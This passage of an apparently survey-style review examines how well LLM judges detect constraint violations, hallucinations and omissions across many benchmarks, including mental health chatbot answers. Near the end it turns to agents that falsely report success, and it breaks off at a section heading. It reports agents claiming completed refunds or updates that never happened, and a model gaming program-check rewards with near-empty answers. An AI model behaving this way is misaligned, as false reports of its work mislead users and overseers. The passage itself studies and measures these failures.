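| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 33% |

Under either reading, fact-checking would miss between 40% and 60% of the off-target answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama 3 8B, it would miss nearly all of them or very few, depending on the reading. The trend with size is weak evidence under both readings, since it depends on two pairs of models. The fact-check also partly tested whether answers met the request, because its prompt included a question about whether the answer neglected any facts that the query required.

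Some off-target answers include a remark that shows they break a constraint in the request. GPT-4o introduced Magellan with the words "Although originally from Portugal". When asked for festivals celebrated only in England, it offered Midsummer, "Despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia". A judge that has the request can use such a remark to detect the broken constraint, whereas a fact-checker would only confirm that the remark is true. Hao and colleagues suggest that these remarks come from training models to explain their reasoning. They also found that the models tended to choose famous subjects even when these were wrong.

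### Requirements that the user never stated

The omission queries in FaithQA state every requirement, so a careful reader can find what an answer leaves out, but real users often leave requirements unstated. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings, which a reader can see in the wording. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but lacks information needed to solve it, and nothing in the wording reveals the gap. A model can fill the gap with an assumption and give a confident answer.

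In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how such gaps affect research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long answers. They first studied 176 cases in which three junior researchers reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer and added something new. The junior researchers added a limit on the scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of the cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed details of these kinds from benchmark questions and gave three agents both versions. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the answers against the full question.

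The answers to the shortened questions covered significantly less of what the user needed, even when only one important detail was missing, but their citations were about as sound as before. With all the details removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims rose by 0.5 percentage points for DR Tulu, a small open agent, and fell by 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, neither a statistically significant change. A detector that checked only the citations would have found almost no difference between the two sets of answers. The agents seldom recognised that a detail was missing, and when they did, they often answered without asking for it.

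People also expect some things without thinking to mention them. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents meet such expectations, using 205 simulated tasks based on phone actions. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and files that have no backup. The agent can find these by checking before it deletes anything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro from 2025, met all of a task's criteria in 48.3% of the tasks. The study included only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the rate on ordinary requests could be quite different.

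When neither the request nor the surroundings contain the missing detail, a model has to ask. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave open models planning puzzles in which the user had hidden goals. No model asked a question without being told to, but the prompts told the models to name the goals straight away, which gave them little reason to ask. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, with another model playing the user, results improved greatly on some types of puzzle. Training can also help. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), models practised on simulated users who wanted a particular image and learned to ask more useful questions, and the improvement carried over to human users.

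Even good questions don't ensure that the answers reach the final product. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models interview a simulated customer who wanted a database tool and began with a vague request. The customer's 17 core requirements came from a real project. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recorded 81.7% of the withheld requirements on average, while the five open-weight models recorded 42% to 49%. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 with far fewer rounds of questions (5.5 against 9.0), so the choice of questions mattered more than their number.

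Across all the models, the final document omitted 21% of the facts the customer disclosed. In one run, Grok 4.7 recorded 82% of the requirements but left out the response-time limits, which were crucial to the project. The high total hid this omission, as with Constraint Score.

These percentages depend on another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, which compared each document with the list of the customer's requirements. Human auditors who checked the results for three of the models agreed with only 70.6% of its verdicts on whether a document had captured a requirement. The judge made these mistakes even though it was given the requirements and didn't have to infer them.

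## Judges asked to check one requirement at a time

Constraint Score adds up a judge's verdicts on single constraints, so it depends on those verdicts being right. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests only those verdicts. The judge receives the request, the response and a ready-made list of constraints, so it doesn't have to work out what the user wants. Violated constraints are user-intent mismatches, although some constraints also require the response to be true or to follow a supplied text.

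### Two sentences without the letter "e"

One of the 141 requests asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". A model replied: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." People then labelled each constraint:

| Constraint | Human label |
|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | Yes |
| No letter "e" | No |
| Correct grammar and real words | Yes |

Annotators could also choose "partial" for constraints that a response meets only in part. They chose "no" here, although "partial" might have fit because the first sentence contains no "e". Even so, three annotators who labelled the same tenth of the data agreed closely (kappa 0.877).

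The requests come from two older benchmarks, InFoBench and *ComplexBench* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write the responses because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint. The 653 constraints fall into eight types: required words, numbers, format, kind of text, required parts, faithfulness to a supplied text, factual correctness and style.

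The main score is accuracy per constraint. For request *i* with *m*ᵢ constraints, let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge's label for constraint *j* matches the human label, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σᵢ *m*ᵢ).

A judge that answered "yes" to all three constraints above would get two out of three right, although it missed the only fault.

### 85% for always answering "yes"

The annotators labelled 555 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A program that always answered "yes" would be 85.0% accurate. Its macro-F1, averaged here over the three labels, would be only 0.31, because its F1 would be zero on "no" and "partial".

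| Judge | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Macro-F1, no reasoning | Macro-F1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.607 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.822 | 0.848 | 0.585 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | – | 0.858 | – | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.518 | 0.569 |
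| Qwen3.5 4B (2026) | 0.853 | – | 0.529 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.770 | – | 0.441 | – |
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | – | 0.306 | – |

Only three of the 11 results beat the program's 85.0%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro's, beat it by five constraints out of 653. Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning got 14 fewer constraints right than the program would, but it had the highest macro-F1 because it was better at the two rare labels.

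Lee and colleagues show the scores for each label only in charts. The judges they plotted did well on "yes", worse on "no" and worst by far on "partial". If Sonnet's F1 on "yes" was around 0.9, its F1 on the other two labels averaged about 0.5. The same assumption gives about 0.3 for Flash-Lite without reasoning. When a constraint was only partly met, most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial", giving full credit for incomplete work.

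But leniency can't explain all the errors. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 147 wrong labels, and only 98 constraints had a human label other than "yes", so it must have marked down at least 49 constraints that the response fully met.

Macro-F1 penalizes a judge equally for labeling a "partial" constraint "no" or "yes", although a "no" would still alert the user to a fault. There are also only 33 "partial" cases, so the small gaps between the leading judges could be due to chance.

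Some of the labels are debatable. In one example, the user asks for a rating for a violent video game and an explanation of at most 50 characters, and the model replies only "R-rated". The annotators marked three constraints "no": that the reply includes an explanation, that the explanation has at most 50 characters, and that it is unemotional. A judge could reasonably mark the length constraint "yes", because a missing explanation doesn't exceed any limit.

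Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four judges tested both with and without it. It also raised accuracy for three of them but lowered it for Flash-Lite, which had scored well on accuracy without reasoning by answering "yes" too readily.

### Verdicts that change

Lee and colleagues also measured how often a judge gives different verdicts on the same prompt, which they call intrinsic inconsistency. They ran each prompt five times with randomness in the choice of words, and counted a constraint as inconsistent unless all five verdicts matched. They also calculated the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. If four runs give "yes" and one gives "partial", the constraint counts as inconsistent on the first measure but scores 40% on the second, because four of the ten pairs disagree.

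To test for procedural inconsistency, they set the randomness to zero and made changes that should not affect the label. In the prompt, for example, they reordered the constraints. In the response, they paraphrased the text or rearranged its parts. In the example above, "glows" became "shimmers", which adds another "e" but leaves the label at "no". People checked every altered response and kept 201 of 282.

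| Judge | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Altered prompt | Altered response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% | 3.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
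| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 14.8% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that altering the response generally matters less than repeating the run. However, they compare a measure that allows five chances for a change with one that allows only one. The "two runs disagree" column is a fairer comparison, and it shows that altering the response caused more changes than repeating the run in six of the 11 rows. GPT-5.2 without reasoning changed its verdict 9.0% of the time when the prompt was rearranged, compared with 4.5% when the same prompt was run again.

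Reasoning improved the macro-F1 of Haiku, Flash-Lite and GPT-5.2 but made their verdicts less stable across repeated runs. Stability is a poor guide to quality, since a program that always answers "yes" never changes its verdict. Harmless changes to the prompt or response did not consistently make judges worse, because they usually corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong.

Lee and colleagues report only how stable the verdicts were for each constraint type, so the benchmark can't show which types judges most often get wrong. When the prompt or response changed, several commercial judges were least stable on faithfulness to a supplied text, and some were also unstable on factual correctness. With altered prompts, Llama also gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read, and counting these raised its rate from 10.5% to 27.6%.

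### How many violations get through

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with only two labels, followed or violated. Sixteen models wrote 6,011 responses to 842 requests and violated about 25% of the constraints. The benchmark reports F1 for each label. The recall and false alarm rates below are rough estimates from those scores and the share of violations.

| Judge | F1 on violations | Recall | False alarm rate |
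|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 0.681 | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 0.610 | 54% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 0.496 | 37% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.335 | 25% | 8% |
| Flagging every constraint | 0.405 | 100% | 100% |

The judges rarely flagged a constraint that the response had met, but they missed between 40% and 75% of the violations. People seem to have missed about a third, so some violations must be hard to spot or open to dispute. The judges had more trouble with constraints on style and on the situation a response should fit than with objective ones.

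*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an even larger imbalance when judges assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Rejecting an output when only a minority of the judges objected worked better than majority voting, but it couldn't fully compensate for how seldom they objected. A statistical correction based on a small set of human labels estimated the overall share of valid outputs to within 1.2 percentage points. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't identify which outputs are faulty.

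### One section instead of the whole document

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested in *LIFT* whether a judge does better when it sees less text. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model writes a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. For instance, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must describe the first official tournament.

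To test the judges, people labelled 305 pairs, each with one constraint and the text it applied to, and found 78 violations. The judge assessed one constraint at a time in two set-ups. In one, it received the full request, with all its constraints, and the complete document. In the other, it received a short request for a single section and only the text that the constraint governed.

| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught, of 78 | Sound pairs flagged, of 227 | Macro-F1 |
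|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | Whole document | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Whole document | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | Relevant part | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | Relevant part | 28 | 39 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | Relevant part | 48 | 72 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Relevant part | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |

When given the whole document, Gemma accepted 292 of the 305 pairs, including 68 of the 78 violations. Qwen2.5 did worse than chance, flagging 10% of the sound pairs but only 5% of the violations. When given only the relevant part, Gemma caught more than three times as many violations and raised three more false alarms.

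Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges given a long document err mostly because they miss the right passage, not because they misjudge it. This fits the difficulty judges have in finding evidence in long sources. But a judge that found nothing relevant should report the content as missing, and these judges accepted almost everything. They may have found similar content in the wrong section. If another section described the first tournament, a judge with the whole document could pass the constraint, while the annotators, who saw only the history section, would mark it as violated.

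Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the judge which section the constraint applies to. The narrower set-up also removed all the other constraints from the request. Showing the judge the whole document with the relevant section marked would help separate these explanations.

Even in the better set-up, Gemma passed 45 of the 78 violations. The paper's main text reports an F1 of 0.73, which is the average of 0.90 on sound pairs and 0.56 on violations. Gemma rated each pair from 1 to 5 and passed anything rated 4 or 5. Goldstein and colleagues had not adjusted this threshold to the human labels. Adding the grading scale to the prompt changed macro-F1 by at most one point.

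The rates may differ on ordinary output because the researchers chose the pairs partly by Qwen2.5's verdicts. Qwen2.5 had rejected 145 of the 305 pairs, and people disagreed with 96 of those rejections, so its false alarm rate of 42% is probably too high.

Gemma is also the judge for LIFT-Bench. At these rates, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two models on the judged constraints would appear as about 8 points.

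### Two tests in which judges did well

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. The study paired 500 constraints from real chats with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to meet the constraint and one meant to violate it.

| Judge | Violations caught | Sound answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (2025) | 98.6% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
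| GPT-oss-120B (2025) | 98.8% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning (2025) | 98.4% | 87.9% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 98.1% | 84.9% | 91.5% |

Judges asked to check one requirement at a time were stricter than the other judges, which had been lenient. Some of their apparent false alarms may be correct, because the models that wrote the answers could have failed to meet the constraint, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand.

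SEQUOR's larger share of violations, half rather than a quarter or less, can't explain the difference, because recall doesn't depend on that share. A larger share should lower a lenient judge's overall accuracy. Gemma was 83% accurate on the LIFT pairs, but with the same recall and false alarm rate it would be only 70% accurate if half of those pairs were violations.

The choice of items is a better explanation. A model told to break a rule will probably break it obviously, just as the errors ChatGPT was asked to make in HaluEval were easier for some detectors to catch than natural ones. Canaverde and colleagues also removed any constraint on which three judges agreed in fewer than 70% of the tasks, then tested those three judges and a fourth. They left out constraints on content, although content is central to the judged part of LIFT-Bench.

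A comparison of two closely related judges suggests the effect could be large. GLM-4.6 had an F1 of 0.531 on violations in IF-RewardBench, which suggests that it caught roughly 43% of them. Its successor, GLM-4.7, caught 98.6% of violations in SEQUOR. A single model update may explain some of that gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report a reliable judge in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, uses GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to check requirements such as a consistent tone or a clear purpose. On 250 responses, the model's agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

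How good this agreement is depends on the share of violations and on whether the figures are plain percentages or corrected for chance, and the paper reports neither. In the full results, GPT-4o-mini passed about 95% of the responses it judged. If it passed the same share of the 250 responses, it flagged about 13. If 0.82 is a plain percentage, the judge and the expert disagreed on 45 responses, and the judge must have passed at least 32 that the expert failed. It would then have caught at most about a quarter of the violations. If 0.82 is corrected for chance, the judge was much better than that.

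The scoring rule also favours a pass, because GPT-4o-mini scores each response out of 10 and a 5, which means "neutral", is enough to pass. GPT-4o-mini found no contradictions in any response from five of the seven models tested, including the small Llama 3.1 8B. Purpura and colleagues take such results as a sign that current models are good at clear and consistent writing, but a lenient judge could also produce them.

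### What a short program checks better

A program can search a text for the letter "e" without a judge, and it will be correct every time while using almost no compute. A language model can easily miss an "e" because it reads tokens instead of separate letters.

Programs are also better suited to counting words, finding required or banned terms, checking for capital letters and testing whether a reply is valid JSON, a standard data format. LIFT-Bench uses them to compare headings with the outline and to check the language of a section. Its judge decides whether a section covers the right content or a table compares the right things. ComplexBench similarly combined rules with a judge in 2024.

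In MCJudgeBench, constraints on words, numbers and format make up about a quarter of the type labels. Programs probably couldn't take over checking all of these. For example, one request asks for a floor plan drawn with text symbols, and a program would need much more than a short search to check whether the outer walls enclose every room.

A program can also run correctly but check the wrong rule. One of MOSAIC's programs calculates the share of sentences with no more than 25 words, and the benchmark passes any response where that share is at least half. A response can therefore pass even if half its sentences are too long. Likewise, a response that uses two of five banned words passes because it avoids the other three. In the video game example, a character counter would count zero characters in the explanation and accept it.

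A response can pass every check a program can make without answering the request. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the IFTrain dataset, rewarding it only for passing program checks. The reward reached its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of the responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, and some contained little more than the required terms. When the reward also included a judge's verdicts on content, the median stayed above 380 words and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

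## Invented and missing content in health advice

A judge that checks single constraints works from a list of requirements, but no such list exists when someone tells a chatbot about thoughts of self-harm and asks for help. That person may need a crisis line number without thinking to ask for it. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested whether judges detect when a mental health chatbot leaves out such information or makes something up.

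### Two faults and the people who labelled them

In this study, a hallucination is false or fabricated content. In one example, a chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist, and invents a statistic about how many psychiatrists favour it. An omission is missing information that is critical to the user's care or safety. In another example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or relative but doesn't mention a crisis line, emergency services or professional help.

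The explorer lists in FaithQA left out something the user had asked for. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, an overlapping team, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), count the absence of essential safety guidance, such as a crisis line, as an omission even if the user didn't request it. They had Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, answer 2,075 mental health questions written by GPT-4o. Annotators found hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers and omissions in 13.2%. On questions about crisis and suicidality, they found hallucinations in 4.3% of the answers and omissions in 36.2%.

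For the main study, three people from different groups (including clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers) labelled each response. When the three did not all agree, a senior expert decided. This process identified 87 hallucinations among 4,418 responses (2.0%) and 124 omissions among 3,368 (3.7%). The researchers also used a public dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with 243 hallucinations and 511 omissions in 994 responses.

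Individual annotators often disagreed with the final labels. Licensed mental health providers had an average F1 of 0.43 and members of the general public 0.67. The average across groups was 0.54, even though the researchers excluded anyone below 0.2. Hussain and colleagues suggest that direct experience of mental health problems helped patients and caregivers do better than the professionals. The labelling rule may also have favoured lay judgments, because a fault that only a clinician recognises can't get three votes, so its label depends on the senior expert.

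### Too few flags for one fault, too many for the other

Each judge read the user's message and the response, then scored invented and missing content separately from 1 to 10. For missing content, 1 means a comprehensive answer, and 2 or 3 means minor gaps. The researchers tried thresholds from 2 to 9 and report the results for 2, which gave the best F1.

The next table covers their own dataset. The last three columns are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The "trained classifier" is the researchers' alternative, described below.

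| Fault | Detector | Recall | Precision | Share of responses faulty | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.093 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 (2025) | 0.154 | 0.146 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Hallucination | o3 (2025) | 0.076 | 0.107 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination | Trained classifier | 0.673 | 0.767 | 47% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
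| Omission | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.667 | 0.538 | 50% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Omission | GPT-5 (2025) | 0.718 | 0.241 | 18% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Omission | o3 (2025) | 0.856 | 0.202 | 18% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Omission | Trained classifier | 0.629 | 0.660 | 51% | 0.34 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations (about 8 of 87) and raised no false alarms. GPT-5 and o3 also missed most of them.

The judges had the opposite problem with omissions. The paper's main text reports that o3 caught every omission with a precision of 18.6%, while its table gives a recall of 85.6% and a precision of 20.2%. If about 18% of the responses contained an omission, flagging every response would also give 100% recall and about 18% precision, so the main text's figures describe a judge that flagged nearly every response.

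The low threshold probably contributed, because it leaves little room for an answer that is good but not fully comprehensive. The prompt may have made this worse, because its list of omissions includes missing caveats, counterpoints and alternative perspectives but not missing crisis lines or other safety guidance. A judge that followed it closely could fault almost any short reply without checking for what the annotators considered critical.

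### An accuracy of 0.90 with nothing caught

The *SAC3* detector (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks whether answers stay consistent when the question is reworded and when a different model answers it, whereas SelfCheckGPT only repeats the same question. On the mental health responses, SAC3 had an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.90 but caught no hallucinations.

Hussain and colleagues explain that SAC3 passed every response. But a detector that never flags anything would be 98% accurate on their full dataset and 50% accurate on a sample in which half the responses are faulty. Their explanation holds only if 10% to 14% of the tested responses contained hallucinations. Otherwise, SAC3 must have flagged some sound responses while missing every faulty one. Either way, the accuracy looks good only because most responses were sound.

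GPT-4o-mini had a similar result on the Kaggle data. Its accuracy was 0.759, just above the 0.756 it would have scored by never flagging anything, and it seems to have caught only 4 of the 243 hallucinations.

### Why a gap is hard to find

A judge can check an invented drug because its name is in the response, but to detect a missing crisis line, it must first determine what a good answer would have contained.

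Models have trouble noticing missing text even when the task requires no expert knowledge. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them an original document and a copy with parts removed, and they did poorly at identifying what was missing. They did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. A judge of health advice has no original answer to compare with and no placeholders.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well LLM judges detect added and missing content in clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Random scoring with no ties would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt or taking votes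 changed how many notes judges flagged but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The method also needs a transcript that contains the missing facts. The message from the user with thoughts of self-harm doesn't contain a crisis line number, so a judge would have to add it to the list from its own knowledge.

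DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested judges on the harder task of detecting incomplete chatbot answers to health questions. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, with GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, scoring highest. On the dataset where clinicians themselves had labelled the omissions in each answer, no judge exceeded 0.56.

Even when a judge and a clinician both labeled an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician thought the answer should include advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The judge's verdict counts as correct, but it wouldn't help anyone add the advice the clinician thought was missing.

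More capable models may simply be more prone to reporting gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers. When two items were missing, the models found them 10% to 15% of the time, yet they added about one unnecessary item to each complete list. More capable models added items more readily but were no better at finding the missing ones. Similarly, o3 had high recall on omissions but a very high false alarm rate.

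### A classifier that learned from the labels

Hussain and colleagues propose splitting the judgment into narrower questions, chosen with the help of experts. A language model scores whether the response contradicts itself, whether the people and things it names seem real, whether its claims fit established knowledge, how much it hedges, and whether its tone suits professional care. A conventional classifier then learns from labelled responses how to weigh these scores and the judge's own two scores.

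This method reached an F1 of 0.717 on hallucinations and 0.637 on omissions. In one example, a chatbot introduced itself as a licensed mental health professional. The judge gave the response a hallucination score of only 2, while the classifier put the probability of a hallucination at 0.79. But when another chatbot made the same false claim indirectly, with the words "like me", the classifier put the probability at 0.0005.

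The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judges. The classifier trained on the same kind of labels that the researchers used to score it, whereas the labels served only to set the judges' threshold. The paper's other experiments show how much this training matters:

- A classifier that used only text statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, had an F1 of 0.661 on hallucinations. It needed no language model, and its balanced accuracy of about 0.67 was well above that of any judge in the table.
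- A majority vote of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, scored 0.370. A classifier trained on the same three models' scores for six aspects of each response, including whether the chatbot posed as a therapist, reached 0.729.

The second result suggests that the judges' scores contained useful information that a simple vote discarded. It is also slightly higher than 0.717, so most of the gain may come from training on the labels rather than from the questions that experts helped choose.

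The test data also make the classifier look better than it would be in practice. The paper describes its F1 of 0.717 as a result under realistic conditions, where about 2% of responses contain hallucinations, but the published accuracy, precision and recall fit a sample in which about half do. At the same recall and false alarm rate, the classifier would catch 59 of the 87 hallucinations in the full dataset and raise about 780 false alarms. Its F1 would be about 0.13 and its precision about 7%, so a clinic that reviewed every flagged response would read roughly 14 for each real hallucination.

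The F1 of 0.637 on omissions is even less impressive, because flagging every response in a sample where half are faulty gives 0.667. GPT-5 reached 0.700 on such a sample after seeing two examples. Balanced accuracy is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the classifier clearly beats GPT-5 on hallucinations (0.75 against 0.56) but only slightly on omissions (0.65 against 0.60).

### Judges that approved known failures

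Giving a judge the right answer doesn't always help. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had two models diagnose 40 rare medical cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns rated the outputs on seven aspects, including the diagnosis, the alternatives considered and the clarity of the writing.

The researchers then gave four judges 142 outputs that the experts had rated as failures, with a score of at most 0.25 out of 1. Each judge also received the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

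| Judge | Failures approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (2024) | 138 of 138 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025) | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

HuatuoGPT is a specialist medical model, but it approved every failure for which it gave a usable score. HuatuoGPT and GPT-4o-mini had also written the outputs, and each tended to rate its own outputs higher than the other judges did.

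GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97.0% of the outputs that failed on alternative diagnoses. It could compare a diagnosis with the correct one, but it could fault the alternatives only by identifying which other diseases the output should have considered, which is much the same problem as finding an omission.

These models are all small, three of them with 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading judges. Ajmal M. and colleagues also tested the models only on failures, so they could not measure a false alarm rate, and a judge that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

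### A judge that agreed with an expert

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had much better results with o3 in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, where they used it to find faults in the step-by-step reasoning of four models that had made diagnoses or predicted deaths from patient records. A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 and confirmed 97.2% of o3's hallucination flags and 97.8% of its omission flags. In the mental health study, only about a fifth of o3's omission flags were correct.

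The task was easier in one important way because an omission here meant leaving out a relevant fact that was in the patient record, so o3 could compare the reasoning with the record.

Most of the omissions also came from one weak model. The judge flagged omissions in 87.8% of Me-LLaMA 70B's reasoning and in at most 3.0% of each of the other three models' reasoning. If all four models contributed equal amounts of reasoning, about 93% of the omission flags concerned Me-LLaMA. A judge can easily have high precision when nearly everything it reads is faulty. Wu and colleagues don't report recall, so o3 may have missed many subtler omissions. The percentages could be based on as few as 36 hallucination flags and 46 omission flags.

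Published studies more often report good agreement between judges and experts than agreement near chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 it compares on raw agreement, judges and experts agreed 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In the ten it compares on kappa, values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement tended to be lower in counselling, where one study found 73% agreement and another found a correlation of only 0.48 between GPT-4o's scores and the experts'.

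The review doesn't give separate figures for invented and missing content, so it can't show how often judges overlook omissions. Some of the raw agreement rates may be high only because faults were rare, as with SAC3's accuracy.

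## Agents that report success on tasks they did not complete

Unlike the mental health chatbots, an agent can act as well as write. It is a language model that calls software tools to look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file. Users rarely watch each step, so they rely on the agent's closing message. An airline's agent might write that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the airline's database shows no record of either. The message reads well, and the error can be found only by checking the database.

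Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it completed a task but did not. The agent's claim is a hallucination because the records contradict it, and usually also a user-intent mismatch because part of the request remains undone.

### Establishing that a task failed

Advani used published runs from two test environments. In tau2-bench, agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program then checks whether the final database matches the one a correct solution would produce. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs.

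Advani searched these agents' closing messages for set phrases to find out which had claimed success. A run counted as a false success if the message had a phrase like "successfully" or "has been processed", and as an honest failure if it had one like "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Runs whose messages had both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

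The labels do not establish that the agent's report was false, as the definition requires. A failed database check means that something in the final state is wrong, but the agent may still have done what its closing message says. For example, if a customer asks for a cancellation and a seat change and the agent only cancels, the message "Your booking has been cancelled" is true. The run still counts as a false success, although a judge looking for a false statement would find none.

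Agents falsely reported success in 45% of their failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but in only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such checks may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that one setting with 15 cases is not enough to establish this.

In AppWorld, coding agents operate personal apps such as email and payments. Some agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret their wording. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, that status was "success".

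### Five judges on tau2-bench

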